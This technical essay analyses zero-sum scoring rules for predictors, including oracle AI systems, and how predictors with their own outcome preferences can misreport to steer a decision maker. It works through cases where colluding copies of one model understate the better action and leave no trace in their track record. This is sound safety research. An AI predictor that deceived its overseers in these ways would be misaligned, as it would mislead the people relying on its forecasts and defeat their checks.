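# Zero-sum scoring of predictors whose goals extend beyond their own score

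## How zero-sum scoring removes the incentive to manipulate, and what it assumes

Zero-sum scoring gives each forecaster its own accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of its rivals, so the group's rewards add up to zero. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a forecaster whose forecast changes what happens can raise its score just by making the world easier to predict. Zero-sum scoring removes that gain, because an easier world raises everybody's score by the same amount. The argument assumes that each forecaster cares only about its own score. But an analyst may own shares in the company being forecast, two consultants may agree to split their fees, and an AI system may come out of training with preferences that nobody intended. The literature mostly mentions such forecasters in passing, and how much of the guarantee still holds for them is largely an open question.

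Much of the interest in this topic comes from AI safety, where one proposal, oracle AI, restricts very capable systems to making predictions. The idea is that a system that only predicts does less harm than one that pursues its own goals. Whether this is true depends on what the system can gain from its predictions. Here, a predictor is a person or AI system that reports probabilities and is scored on them, and the decision maker is whoever uses those reports to choose an action.

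### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For an event that either happens (outcome 1) or does not (outcome 0), the Brier score of a reported probability p is −(p − outcome)². A perfect forecast earns 0, and a forecast that is certain but wrong earns −1. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that developers use the negative of the logarithmic score as the loss for training current large language models.

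Suppose a predictor believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it expects a Brier score of 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, it expects −0.25, and if it hedges and reports 0.5, it expects −0.25 as well. In general, the expected Brier score of a report p when the true probability is q is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The squared difference is the expected score that a predictor loses by reporting something other than its true belief. It is zero only when p = q. The remainder, −q(1 − q), depends on how uncertain the event is, and no report can change it as long as q stays fixed. A rule is called strictly proper if reporting the true belief is the only way to get the highest expected score. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. With natural logarithms, a predictor that believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected score of −0.61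 if it reports 0.7 and −0.76 if it reports 0.9. But a predictor that gives probability zero to something that then happens loses one point under the Brier rule and infinitely many under the logarithmic rule.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction is performative when it changes the probability of the thing it predicts. For example, a forecast of high inflation can raise prices by prompting people to buy before prices rise. In such cases the true probability q depends on the report, so the predictor can influence −q(1 − q), the score it expects when it reports honestly. That score is −0.25 when the event has an even chance, −0.16 when it has a 20% chance, and zero when the outcome is certain. Other strictly proper rules also give higher expected scores to honest forecasts of more lopsided probabilities, so a predictor with influence gains by making the outcome more certain.

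Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calculated how far a predictor gains by misreporting when its forecast influences the outcome. In one of his models, a report r moves the true probability from p to αr + (1 − α)p, where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the influence. Under the quadratic (Brier) rule, with α below one half and without the penalty for misreporting that Chan also includes, the best report is p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α). If p = 0.7 and α = 0.25, the predictor maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.8. This moves the probability to 0.725 and gives an expected score of −0.205, compared with −0.21 for an honest report of 0.7. The best report is too high when p is above one half and too low when p is below it. Penalties bring it closer to the truth, but Chan proves that, for every strictly proper rule, no penalty of the kind he models makes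 the truth optimal unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

The report of 0.8 is also inaccurate, because publishing it makes the probability 0.725. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the score-maximising report is generally not a fixed point (a forecast that is accurate once published).

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows the harm more clearly with a medical example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the predictor reports 90%, these patients get the care, most of them live, and the forecast scores badly. The report that scores best is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care. The patients then die at a rate of 90%, and the forecast is off by 20 points, less than with any other report.

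### Conditional predictions, and the lie that no outcome tests

An obvious repair is to ask for conditional predictions of what will happen if the unit gives extra care and what will happen if it does not, but a predictor can still use these to influence the decision. A forecast affects the world through what people do in response to it, so a forecast that takes the response as given has no further influence on its own outcome. However, the decision maker compares the conditional predictions and acts on the comparison, and only the prediction for the chosen action can be checked against what happens. In the hospital, a predictor can truthfully report a 90% risk without care and falsely report an even higher risk with it. The unit then withholds care, so the false prediction is never tested.

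In the simplest case, a decision maker chooses between action A, which leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5, and action B, which does so with probability 0.2. The decision maker wants the good outcome and picks A if the reports are honest. Hudson's forum post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* uses these numbers with the logarithmic score; the Brier figures below are a new calculation. A single predictor that reports honestly has an expected score of −0.25, because the decision maker takes A. If it instead reports 0.1 for A and the true 0.2 for B, the decision maker takes B and the predictor's expected score is −0.16. The predictor gains 0.09 by lying about A, the action not taken, and the probability of the good outcome falls by 30 percentage points. Overstating B brings no such gain. The predictor would have to report more than 0.5 for B to beat an honest 0.5 for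 A, and because the decision maker then takes B, that misreport lowers the expected score by at least 0.3² = 0.09, which cancels the gain.

Othman and Sandholm proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that if a decision maker always takes the action that looks best on a single predictor's reports, no rule in the wide class of symmetric scoring rules makes the predictor reveal which action is truly best. A scoring rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the score, so it measures accuracy alone, regardless of which outcomes the decision maker likes. Two ways around this result were known before Hudson, who finds drawbacks in both. The decision maker can choose at random, giving every action some chance, but then it will sometimes take an action it believes is terrible. Or it can reward the predictor in proportion to how well things turn out, but then it must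 put a number on its own satisfaction, and the predictor has a reason to tamper with that number.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's way round keeps the symmetric score and adds a second predictor. Let s(p, q) be the expected score of a report p under a strictly proper rule when the truth is q. There are n predictors, the decision maker takes action a, the truth about that action is q_a, and predictor i has reported p_i,a for it. Hudson (2024), in the preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, defines the zero-sum score of predictor i as

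S_i = s(p_i,a, q_a) − [sum of s(p_j,a, q_a) over all rivals j] / (n − 1).

Each accuracy score enters the total once with weight 1 and n − 1 times with weight −1/(n − 1), so the scores S_i always add up to zero.

The Brier rule shows what the subtraction does. For two predictors, the term −q(1 − q) appears in both accuracy scores and cancels, which leaves

S_1 = (p_2 − q)² − (p_1 − q)².

The predictability of the chosen action cancels out, leaving only the two predictors' errors, and predictor 1 controls only its own. For the same reason, a predictor gains nothing by making the world harder to predict, a concern that a reader raised in a comment on Hudson's post.

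Predictors can disagree, so the decision maker needs a way to combine their reports. Under the preprint's "optimistic rule", it judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives it, then takes the action that looks best. The published version calls the same property "independent from suboptimal alternatives". If three predictors give A a chance of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the decision maker uses 0.6 for A. The table applies this rule and the zero-sum Brier score to the A/B example, again with freshly calculated figures.

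| Predictor 1 reports (A, B) | Predictor 2 reports (A, B) | Action taken | Accuracy scores | Zero-sum scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2 | A | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | B | −0.16, −0.16 | 0, 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2 | A | −0.41, −0.25 | −0.16, +0.16 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.2 | B | −0.32, −0.16 | −0.16, +0.16 |

When both predictors understate A, they steer the decision maker to B, as the single predictor did. Both accuracy scores rise, but neither predictor gains because the increases cancel under zero-sum scoring. The arrangement is also unstable. If predictor 2 instead tells the truth about A, the decision maker chooses A, predictor 1's false prediction is scored against the actual outcome, and predictor 2 gains 0.16.

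Optimism matters here because it lets one honest predictor overrule any number of pessimists. Suppose the decision maker instead averages the reports, and seven predictors all give A a chance of 0 and B its true chance of 0.2. By changing its reports, one predictor could raise the average for A to at most 1/7 (about 0.14) and lower the average for B to no less than 0.17. The decision maker still takes B and no predictor can profit by deviating, so the false reports about A are an equilibrium. (This example is not Hudson's, but it illustrates his remark that a lone predictor among three or more cannot always undo the others' misreports.) With only two predictors, averaging works if the decision maker's preferences satisfy independence, a standard consistency condition that expected-utility maximisers meet. With more than two, it works if groups of predictors can act together. Hudson concedes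 that optimism may be hard to stick to, because a decision maker who sees two conflicting forecasts may be unwilling to discard the more pessimistic one.

### The main theorem

Hudson's theorem concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. It holds for two or more predictors, with a zero-sum score and the optimistic rule. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action it would take if it knew the truth, and every predictor reports truthfully about that action. It is also an equilibrium for every predictor to report truthfully about all actions.

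The proof uses a lemma that every predictor's expected score is zero in any equilibrium. A predictor that reports the truth about every action has an expected accuracy score at least as high as any rival's, whichever action the decision maker takes, so its expected zero-sum score is at least zero. Every predictor has this option, so none has an expected score below zero in equilibrium. Since the scores add up to zero, none can have an expected score above zero either.

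Call the truly best action a*. The proof then excludes two kinds of misreport.

1. In equilibrium, no report makes any action look better than the truth about a*. Suppose one did. The decision maker would then take some action on the strength of an inflated report about it. Any predictor other than the author of that report could tell the truth about the same action without changing the decision, because under the optimistic rule the inflated report still governs. The truthful predictor would have the highest possible accuracy score, the inflator a lower one, and so the truthful predictor would earn more than zero. By the lemma, that cannot happen in an equilibrium.

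2. In equilibrium, no predictor makes a* look worse than it is. Suppose one did. Any other predictor could report the truth about a*. Inflated reports are already excluded, so a* would then look best and the decision maker would take it. The understatement would meet an outcome, and the truthful predictor would again earn more than zero, which the lemma rules out.

In the reports that remain, every predictor tells the truth about a* and no other action looks better, so the decision maker takes a*. In the A/B example, ruling out inflated reports removes the 0.6 for B, and ruling out understatements removes the 0.1 for A.

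The theorem establishes less about the actions not taken. Reports on those actions do not enter a predictor's score, so it has no reason to lie about them and no strict reason to tell the truth. The errors in these reports are limited, however, because a rival can exploit a large enough error by overstating the action's probability so that it is taken. The limit depends on the true probabilities. Suppose that B's true probability is 0.4 instead of 0.2. If one predictor reports 0.1 for B, the other can report slightly more than 0.5, which makes the decision maker take B. The second predictor then wins because its report is off by about 0.1 and the first predictor's is off by 0.3. Reports on B below 0.3 therefore cannot survive in equilibrium. In the main example, where B's true probability is 0.2, the rival would have to overstate B by 0.3 to get it taken. B can be understated by at most 0.2,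 so any report between 0 and 0.5 can survive. (Both calculations are new.) Hudson also describes a decision rule that makes honesty strictly best for every action, in which the decision maker always chooses an action the predictors disagree about if there is one. This rule is of little practical use, because the slightest noise in the reports leads the decision maker to an arbitrary action.

Hudson also proves that no symmetric score outside this family gives the guarantee. In the preprint's version, if a symmetric scoring rule and a decision rule together give the guarantee, the scoring rule is zero-sum. The post and the published paper state the result more carefully. The post adds the condition that honesty about whichever action is taken must be strictly best, since otherwise one could change the score in odd ways away from equilibrium without affecting the result. The published paper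 allows an extra term in the formula that depends only on the rivals' reports. Predictor i cannot influence that term, so it does not weaken the incentive for honesty, but it means the scores need not add up to zero. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, and that a designer has to build in the subtraction deliberately. The theorem does not cover scores that depend on which outcomes the decision maker likes, because those are not symmetric.

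### What the theorem assumes

Every step of the proof assumes that a predictor's utility equals its score. If a predictor "could earn more than zero", the proof concludes that it will. But a predictor that also wanted B to happen might decline the gain. A commenter on Hudson's post, discussing traders in a betting market, points out that zero-sum pairing removes the motive to manipulate in order to make prediction easier, but a trader with preferences about the world keeps its other motives.

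Hudson regards the assumption of shared beliefs as the main gap. It requires that all predictors know the true probabilities for every action, and that each knows the others do. Without this, even predictors that care only about their scores can gain by steering the decision. Suppose the true chances are still 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, but predictor 2 sincerely believes they are 0.4 and 0.45. If predictor 1 is honest, the decision maker takes A and predictor 1 scores (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01. If predictor 1 instead reports 0.1 for A and stays honest about B, the highest forecasts are 0.4 for A and 0.45 for B, both from predictor 2. The decision maker then takes B, and predictor 1 scores (0.45 − 0.2)² = 0.0625. Predictor 1 gains by hiding the merits of A so that it is scored on B, where its rival's error is larger. This calculation is not in Hudson's paper, but it illustrates the mechanism he describes,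 in which a badly informed rival no longer acts as a check.

He suggests using copies of one model as the predictors, since copies would automatically share the same beliefs. This requires each copy to treat the other's report as outside its control. He reports some encouraging experiments with slightly different predictions from one model, but doubts that any scoring rule can ensure honesty in general when predictors hold private information.

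The theorem also assumes that a predictor affects the world only through its report, and that the report has an effect only by influencing which of the listed actions the decision maker chooses. Another commenter on the post imagines a predictor that bribes the favourite in a presidential election to drop out and then bets on the other candidate. Zero-sum scoring does not discourage this and may encourage it, since the surprise lowers only the rivals' scores. Hudson replies that a predictive model can by default only predict. Vague descriptions of the actions cause a milder form of the problem. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast can still influence what the diner orders there, so the prediction is again performative within the chosen action. More detailed descriptions reduce this influence, and Hudson shows that a decision maker can search even a very long list of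 actions by repeatedly splitting it in half.

To study predictors that break the first of these assumptions, one needs a utility with more in it than the score. The following form, which is an extension of Hudson's set-up and does not appear in his work, is general enough for the cases that matter:

U_i = k·S_i + v_i + [sum over rivals j of w_ij·k·S_j] + t_i.

The stakes, k, are the number by which all accuracy scores are multiplied, so predictor i receives a reward of k·S_i. The term v_i is its outcome preference, the value it puts on an action being taken or an outcome occurring, apart from its score. The weight w_ij is how it values rival j's reward, positive for goodwill and negative for spite. The term t_i is the net amount it receives in side payments from other predictors, negative if it pays more than it gets. When v_i, t_i and all the weights are zero, U_i is k times the zero-sum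 score, and the theorem holds for any positive k. When any of these terms is present, the size of k matters because it determines how much reward a predictor loses for each misreport that an outcome exposes.

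## Predictors that prefer some outcomes: what it costs them to steer a decision

A predictor's preference for some outcomes does not distort its forecast if nobody acts on the forecast. For example, a drug company that forecasts the coming flu season may sell more vaccine in a bad one. If its report cannot affect the season or anyone's purchases, its sales do not depend on what it reports. A risk-neutral predictor (one that cares only about its average total reward) then reports its true belief, because its report affects only its score. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) make this point about traders in prediction markets in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, using the flu example.

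A risk-averse predictor may hedge, which means using its score as a kind of insurance. Chen and colleagues note this possibility and leave it out of their model, but a short calculation gives its size. Under any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, the best report for a risk-averse predictor satisfies

reported odds = believed odds × (value of an extra unit of reward if the event happens) / (value of an extra unit if it does not).

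Suppose the company thinks bad and mild seasons are equally likely, but an extra dollar is worth half as much to it in a bad season because vaccine sales have already made it rich. It then reports a one-third probability of a bad season, or odds of 1 to 2. It accepts a worse score in a bad season to get a better one in a mild season, when it needs the money more. Zero-sum scoring does not remove this distortion, because the company still controls only its own accuracy score.

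For a risk-neutral predictor, the preference starts to matter when somebody acts on the report. In the flu example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention buy vaccine according to the forecast, so the company can gain by overstating the flu, whereas a hedging company would understate it. Zero-sum scoring also leaves the motive to overstate in place, as a commenter on *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, very probably Jeremy Gillen, noted about traders. The remark takes up a question about duplicating traders that Gillen had put to Hudson in *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*.

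### One predictor wants the worse action

The damage such a preference does depends on how much score the predictor gives up by acting on it. The results below are new calculations that extend Hudson's set-up. They use the same two actions as before, and both predictors know the true chances, 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. One, the interested predictor, places a value of v on B being taken, in addition to its score. Its rival cares only about its own score. Predictions are scored with the Brier score at stakes k, and the decision maker uses the optimistic rule.

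If the rival is honest, the interested predictor cannot get B by understating A's chances, because the decision maker uses the rival's forecast of 0.5 for A and ignores anything lower. The interested predictor must instead report slightly more than 0.5 for B. The decision maker then takes B, which tests the false forecast. That forecast is off by 0.3, so the interested predictor expects to lose 0.3² × k = 0.09k. Lying is worthwhile if v is greater than 0.09k.

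The same reasoning works for any pair of actions. If the better action beats the worse one by d, the interested predictor has to overstate the worse one by d, and this costs it k·d². It will steer the decision whenever v exceeds that amount. Against an honest rival, a predictor that values an action at v can therefore cost the decision maker up to

d = √(v/k)

in the probability of the good outcome.

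Because of the square root, preventing small losses requires large stakes. Suppose a supplier earns $1 million if the decision maker picks its product, and the decision maker wants to lose no more than 5 percentage points to the supplier's forecasts. The stakes must then be at least $1 million / 0.05² = $400 million, which is the amount a forecaster loses if it is certain and wrong. Halving the tolerated loss to 2.5 points would quadruple the required stakes.

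Preferences about outcomes are easier to counter. Suppose the predictor doesn't care which action the decision maker takes, but values preventing the good outcome at w. Steering the decision from A to B lowers the probability of the good outcome by d, which is worth w·d to the predictor and costs it k·d². The predictor gains only if d is less than w/k, so the largest loss to the decision maker is w/k. If w is $1 million, a k of $20 million is enough to keep the loss below 5 percentage points. If the decision maker has many actions of every quality to choose from, the predictor will stop short of w/k, because it gets its largest net gain, w²/(4k), by steering to an action that is w/(2k) worse than the best.

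However, no finite stakes remove the incentive completely. When two actions are almost equally good for the decision maker, a predictor gives up almost no score by tipping the choice, even if the choice matters enormously to it. The bounds limit only the harm measured by the probability of the outcome the decision maker asked about, not harm that the forecasts leave out.

The bounds above also assume only two outcomes. Suppose the decision maker values failure at 0, success at 1 and some spectacular result at 100, and neither action can produce the spectacular result. To make B look as good as A, the predictor can move 0.3 of probability from failure to success. Under the usual Brier rule for several outcomes, which adds up the squared errors, this lowers its expected score by 2 × 0.3² = 0.18k. Moving 0.003 from failure to the spectacular result raises the expected value of B by the same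 0.3, but lowers the predictor's expected score by only 2 × 0.003² = 0.000018k, which is ten thousand times less. A predictor can therefore steer a decision maker that acts on tiny chances of huge benefits while losing very little score, and the bounds apply to such a decision maker only after an adjustment for the range of its values.

### Why the rival does not stop it

In Hudson's proof, competition protects the decision maker because a truthful predictor gains when a rival's error is tested. It still gains when the rival prefers some outcomes. If the interested predictor overstates B and the decision maker takes it, the honest predictor scores +0.09k and the interested predictor −0.09k. But the interested predictor is willing to accept that loss, and the honest predictor has a reason to let the lie stand because it gains from it. To block the lie, the honest predictor would have to report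 more than 0.5 for A, say 0.51. The decision maker would then return to A, and the honest predictor would lose 0.0001k for its own exaggeration and give up the 0.09k gain.

The proof breaks down here. The lemma rules out an expected score below zero, but the interested predictor accepts one because v compensates for the loss.

The rival may also report dishonestly. When the decision maker takes B, the rival's forecast for A is never tested, so the rival can report any number for A as long as B still wins. If it reports 0.6, the interested predictor has to report slightly more than 0.6 for B and loses 0.16k, which the rival gains. A rival that knows v can increase this loss. If v is 0.29k, the rival can report as much as 0.7 for A. The interested predictor then loses 0.25k to get B, for a net gain of 0.04k. It would also gain 0.04k by giving up on B and reporting A honestly, since the decision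 maker would then take A and test the rival's forecast of 0.7. If the rival reports more than 0.7, the interested predictor gives up. In this example, the decision maker sees forecasts of about 0.7 for both actions, though the true chances are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B.

Steering the decision can also mean giving up less than 0.09k. Suppose both predictors report 0.35 for A, while the interested one reports slightly more than 0.35 for B and the rival reports an honest 0.2. The decision maker takes B, where the interested predictor is off by 0.15 and loses 0.0225k to the rival. The rival has no reason to tell the truth about A. The decision maker would then take A, where the interested predictor's forecast is also off by 0.15, so the rival would again gain 0.0225k. If the interested predictor told the truth about A, it would gain 0.0225k from the rival's understatement. It therefore sticks with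 B only if v is at least the loss plus the forgone gain, 0.0225k + 0.0225k = 0.045k.

The lowest value of v at which any equilibrium leads to B is 0.045k, half the earlier threshold. When v is between 0.045k and 0.09k, honest reporting by both predictors is still an equilibrium, but so is the steered pattern. A designer who wants a guarantee that holds in every equilibrium must therefore replace √(v/k) with √(2v/k), and w/k with 2w/k. This raises the supplier's $400 million to $800 million.

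When all the other predictors are honest, adding more of them does not change how much a predictor loses by lying, but it reduces how much each rival gains. With ten predictors, one that overstates B by 0.3 still loses 0.09k, and each of its nine rivals gains 0.01k.

### Other scores and other ways of combining forecasts

Under the logarithmic score, overstating B from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the predictor's expected score by k × [0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5)], or about 0.19k. For two outcomes, this expected loss is always at least 2k·d², which is twice the Brier loss. That advantage means little by itself, because a designer could double the Brier stakes. The more important difference appears near certainty. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.999 and B with probability 0.9. Reporting B as equal to A lowers the expected score by 0.0098k under the Brier rule and by about 0.37k under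 the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic score is therefore much better at deterring a predictor from passing off a fairly reliable option as a very reliable one. It does this through very large penalties for rare surprises, which also fall on an honest predictor whose estimate is slightly wrong.

The way the decision maker combines forecasts matters more. Suppose it averages them, and the rival is honest. Understating A now helps the interested predictor, because an average gives weight to low forecasts, and it carries no penalty, because the forecast for A is not tested if B is chosen. The predictor reports 0 for A and slightly more than 0.3 for B. The averages are 0.25 for A and slightly more than 0.25 for B, so the decision maker chooses B. The predictor's forecast for B is off by about 0.1, so it loses about 0.01k in score, one ninth of what it loses under the optimistic rule.

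But the rival can punish this lie by lowering its own forecast for B to 0.1. The average for B then falls to 0.2, and the decision maker goes back to A. The interested predictor's report of 0 for A is now off by 0.5, so the rival earns 0.25k instead of 0.01k. The rival can also protect A in advance by reporting 0 for B. The interested predictor then has to report more than 0.5 for B, which loses it 0.09k. It gets 0.04k back because the rival's false report of 0 is also scored against the outcome, so its net loss is 0.05k.

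This makes averaging less predictable than the optimistic rule. The decision maker takes A in some equilibrium only if v is at most 0.05k. A stable pair of reports leads to B only once v reaches about 0.36k, where the interested predictor reports 0 for A and 0.67 for B, and the rival reports 0.87 for A. Between 0.05k and 0.36k, one predictor can always gain by changing its report, so neither decision is stable. In this example, the right decision stops being stable at a smaller outcome preference under averaging than under the optimistic rule.

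Hudson shows that when predictors care only about their scores, the decision maker can also pick one at random and follow its forecasts. Under this rule, an interested predictor does best to misreport both actions by the same amount, giving 0.35 for A and slightly more for B. Its forecast is then off by 0.15 whichever predictor the decision maker follows, so it loses 0.0225k in score. It gets B half the time, which is worth v/2, so lying is worthwhile once v exceeds 0.045k. The lie does less damage, though, because the honest rival decides the other half of the cases. In a group of ten with nine honest members, the interested predictor controls only a tenth of the decisions.

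| Score and decision rule | Interested predictor reports (A, B) | Cost of the lie | Lie pays if v exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, optimistic | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.09k | 0.09k |
| Logarithmic, optimistic | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.19k | 0.19k |
| Brier, average | 0, 0.3 | 0.01k | 0.01k |
| Brier, one predictor at random | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.0225k | 0.045k |

The table is for two predictors, where the rival reports honestly and does not react. The forecast for B must be slightly above the number shown.

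A cautious decision maker might instead judge each action by its least favourable forecast, the opposite of the optimistic rule. An interested predictor can then steer the decision to B without losing any score. It reports 0 for A and the truth for B, the decision maker takes B, and the outcome tests only the honest forecast. The rival can at most force a tie by also reporting 0 for B. Under the optimistic rule, which looks reckless, a lone manipulator has to lie about the action it wants taken, so the outcome tests the lie.

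### Both predictors want the worse action

So far the rival has been indifferent between the actions. Now suppose both predictors value B at v. Each reports the true 0.2 for B and slightly less than 0.2 for A. The highest forecast for A is below the highest forecast for B, so the decision maker takes B. Both predictors are right about B, so both score zero.

One predictor could deviate by reporting truthfully on A. The decision maker would then take A, the other predictor's forecast would be off by 0.3, and the truthful predictor would earn 0.09k. But it would lose B, which it values at v. If v is at least 0.09k for both predictors, neither gains by deviating, so the false reports are an equilibrium. The predictors don't need an agreement, side payments or any communication to sustain it.

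The further both predictors understate A, the more one of them gains by defecting. If both report 0.1 for A, a predictor that defects earns 0.16k, so the pattern holds only if both value B at 0.16k or more. Two predictors that want B are therefore safest if they understate A by as little as possible.

Zero-sum scoring still helps here, since under ordinary accuracy scores the two predictors would gain by understating A even if neither cared about B. But once both prefer B strongly enough, the score lost by acting on that preference falls from 0.09k to zero, because the rival that would have reported A accurately to raise its own score now also prefers B.

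The preferences don't have to be equal. Suppose the rival values B at only 0.045k, half of what the free pattern requires. The more eager predictor can then make defection less attractive by overstating B slightly, reporting 0.275 for B while both predictors report just under 0.275 for A. A defector has less to gain because A is understated by less, and the overstatement of B gives the rival a small gain if it doesn't defect. The eager predictor loses about 0.006k, which is worthwhile if it values B at about 0.056k or more. A rival with a weak preference in the same direction is therefore much less of an obstacle than an indifferent one.

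The two kinds of steering look different to the decision maker. When one predictor wants B and the other is honest, they disagree about B, with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.2. If the same choice comes up twenty times, B succeeds about four times rather than the ten implied by the exaggerated forecast, so the decision maker can see the exaggeration in the record. When both want B, they agree about everything and every forecast that gets tested matches the outcomes, so the decision maker would see no sign of a problem in their agreement or their track record.

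This complicates Hudson's suggestion of using copies of one model, because copies would presumably share outcome preferences as well as beliefs. Copies best satisfy the theorem's assumption about beliefs, but they are also the predictors most likely to share preferences.

A single predictor that cares only about its score is enough to stop the others from steering the decision without losing score. Suppose such a predictor joins two that want B. It reports 0.5 for A, because the others' understatements will earn it 0.09k if the decision maker takes A. To get B, one of the first two now has to report more than 0.5 for it and lose 0.09k. Each would prefer the other to do this, since the one that stays honest gets B and also gains 0.045k, half of the liar's loss. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and it can end with nobody volunteering. The third predictor therefore makes steering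 harder but not impossible.

It is less clear whether two predictors would find the pattern in which neither loses score on their own. Starting from honest reports, neither gains by being the only one to understate A, because the other's forecast still determines the decision. If one is already losing 0.09k to get B, the other has no reason to reduce that loss, since it gains what the first loses. The pattern is stable once reached, but reaching it requires matching expectations or the kind of deal that binding promises and repeated dealings make possible.

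### Predictors that want opposite things

Opposed preferences may not cancel out. Suppose one predictor values B at v_B and the other values A at v_A. Under the optimistic rule, each can raise its forecast for the action it prefers, and the decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast.

Consider the supporter of B when its opponent reports x for A, where x is at least 0.5. To win, it must report slightly more than x for B, at a cost of k(x − 0.2)². If it gives up and reports honestly, the decision maker takes A and the opponent's exaggeration earns it k(x − 0.5)². Winning means paying the first amount and forgoing the second, so it keeps bidding only while v_B exceeds

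k[(x − 0.5)² + (x − 0.2)²].

For the supporter of A, the two amounts are swapped. Winning lowers its score by k(x − 0.5)² and means forgoing k(x − 0.2)², so the sum is the same. Both sides therefore use the same limit, which rises with the bid as follows:

| Winning forecast x | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value needed to keep bidding | 0.09k | 0.17k | 0.29k | 0.45k | 0.65k | 0.89k |

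If v_B is 0.29k and v_A is 0.17k, the supporter of A drops out at 0.6, while the supporter of B would go up to 0.7. In equilibrium, B wins with a forecast between those values, although its true chance is 0.2. The winning predictor gives up between 0.16k and 0.25k, which the losing predictor gains. If the values of v_A and v_B are swapped, A wins. The decision is then correct, but the decision maker believes that A has a chance of 0.6 to 0.7 when its true chance is 0.5.

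Once the bidding has started, the stronger preference wins, regardless of which action is better. Accuracy gives the supporter of A an advantage only at the start, when it can report 0.5 for A without any error, so a supporter of B with a value below 0.09k cannot gain by challenging it. Above that level, the advantage disappears because two effects cancel exactly. Exaggerating A loses less score than exaggerating B, but the supporter of A also gives up more score by winning, because it would have scored well against the inflated forecast for B.

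If both values exceed 0.89k, each predictor reports certainty for its favourite action, and the choice depends on how the decision maker breaks ties. Averaging does no better here, because each predictor gives its favourite action 1 and the other 0, so both averages are 0.5 and the forecasts contain no information.

One possible opponent for the supporter of B is a predictor that shares the decision maker's goal. If this predictor values the good outcome at w, it values A over B by 0.3w, because A makes the good outcome 30 percentage points more likely. It will defend A against a supporter of B whose stake is smaller than 0.3w, while a rival interested only in its score would not. But it may have to exaggerate to do so, in which case the decision maker takes the right action based on an inaccurate prediction.

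### What economists have proved about competing experts

Economists have studied interested experts for decades, mostly without scoring rules. Their results differ according to what stops an expert from lying.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume that experts can hide facts but cannot misstate them, because the decision maker can check what they disclose. If, for every wrong decision, at least one expert prefers the decision that full information would lead to, that expert has a reason to disclose the facts that would overturn the wrong one. Competition between experts therefore leads even an unsophisticated decision maker, who takes the disclosed facts at face value, to the right choice. In the A/B example, a predictor that favored A and could prove that A's chance is 0.5 and B's is 0.2 would get A chosen, however much the other predictor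 cared about B.

Scored predictors, unlike the parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model, cannot prove their claims. The decision maker can't tell whether a forecast of 0.5 for B is honest, because the outcome arrives only after the decision. Lying lowers an expert's expected score, but an expert with a strong enough preference over outcomes will lie anyway. This explains why opposing interests guarantee the right decision in Milgrom and Roberts's model but lead to a bidding war under the optimistic rule.

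*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies experts who know the truth but cannot prove it, and who are neither scored nor penalized for what they say. They speak one after the other to a decision maker who knows their biases and discounts their advice accordingly. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting the less biased one alone. Consulting both always helps when their biases are opposed, and a further round of rebuttal can then sometimes bring out the whole truth.

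The first of these results matches the case where both predictors want B. The second fits less well, mainly because Krishna and Morgan's decision maker interprets each message in light of the speaker's interests, while a decision maker using the optimistic rule takes the highest forecast literally. A decision maker who knew that one predictor favoured B would have good reason to distrust its forecast of 0.5 for B. But the optimistic rule's guarantee depends on applying it mechanically, and a decision maker who interprets forecasts is no longer using the rule in Hudson's theorem. The question also becomes harder when the biases are hidden, a case that research on prediction markets covers in detail.

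Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study senders who design tests and must publish the results. They find that competition can increase or reduce the information revealed. They also identify the condition under which competition never reveals less than collusion would, whatever the senders want: each sender, acting alone, can move from what the group reveals to any more informative result the group could produce.

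The optimistic rule meets a condition of this kind only for understatement. A single honest forecast for A corrects the error if everyone else understates A, but if one predictor overstates B, no honest forecast for B can lower the highest one. (The comparison is loose, since Gentzkow and Kamenica's senders cannot lie about their results.) This asymmetry is harmless when predictors care only about their scores, because a predictor always loses points by overstating an action that the decision maker then takes. A predictor that also prefers some outcomes may accept that loss, and no truthful forecast from a rival can correct the error.

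## Self-fulfilling forecasts: how a slight preference selects the outcome

If a predictor tries to get an action chosen by overstating how well it will turn out, it loses score when the actual outcome is observed. But if any of several forecasts would come true once published, a predictor can influence the outcome without losing score by choosing among them. This arises mainly when many people react to one public forecast, rather than when a single decision maker chooses from a list of actions.

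### Forecasts that come true

Let f(p) be the probability of an event after somebody publishes the forecast p. The forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still accurate after people react to it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because a predictor that reports one still believes it after it is published.

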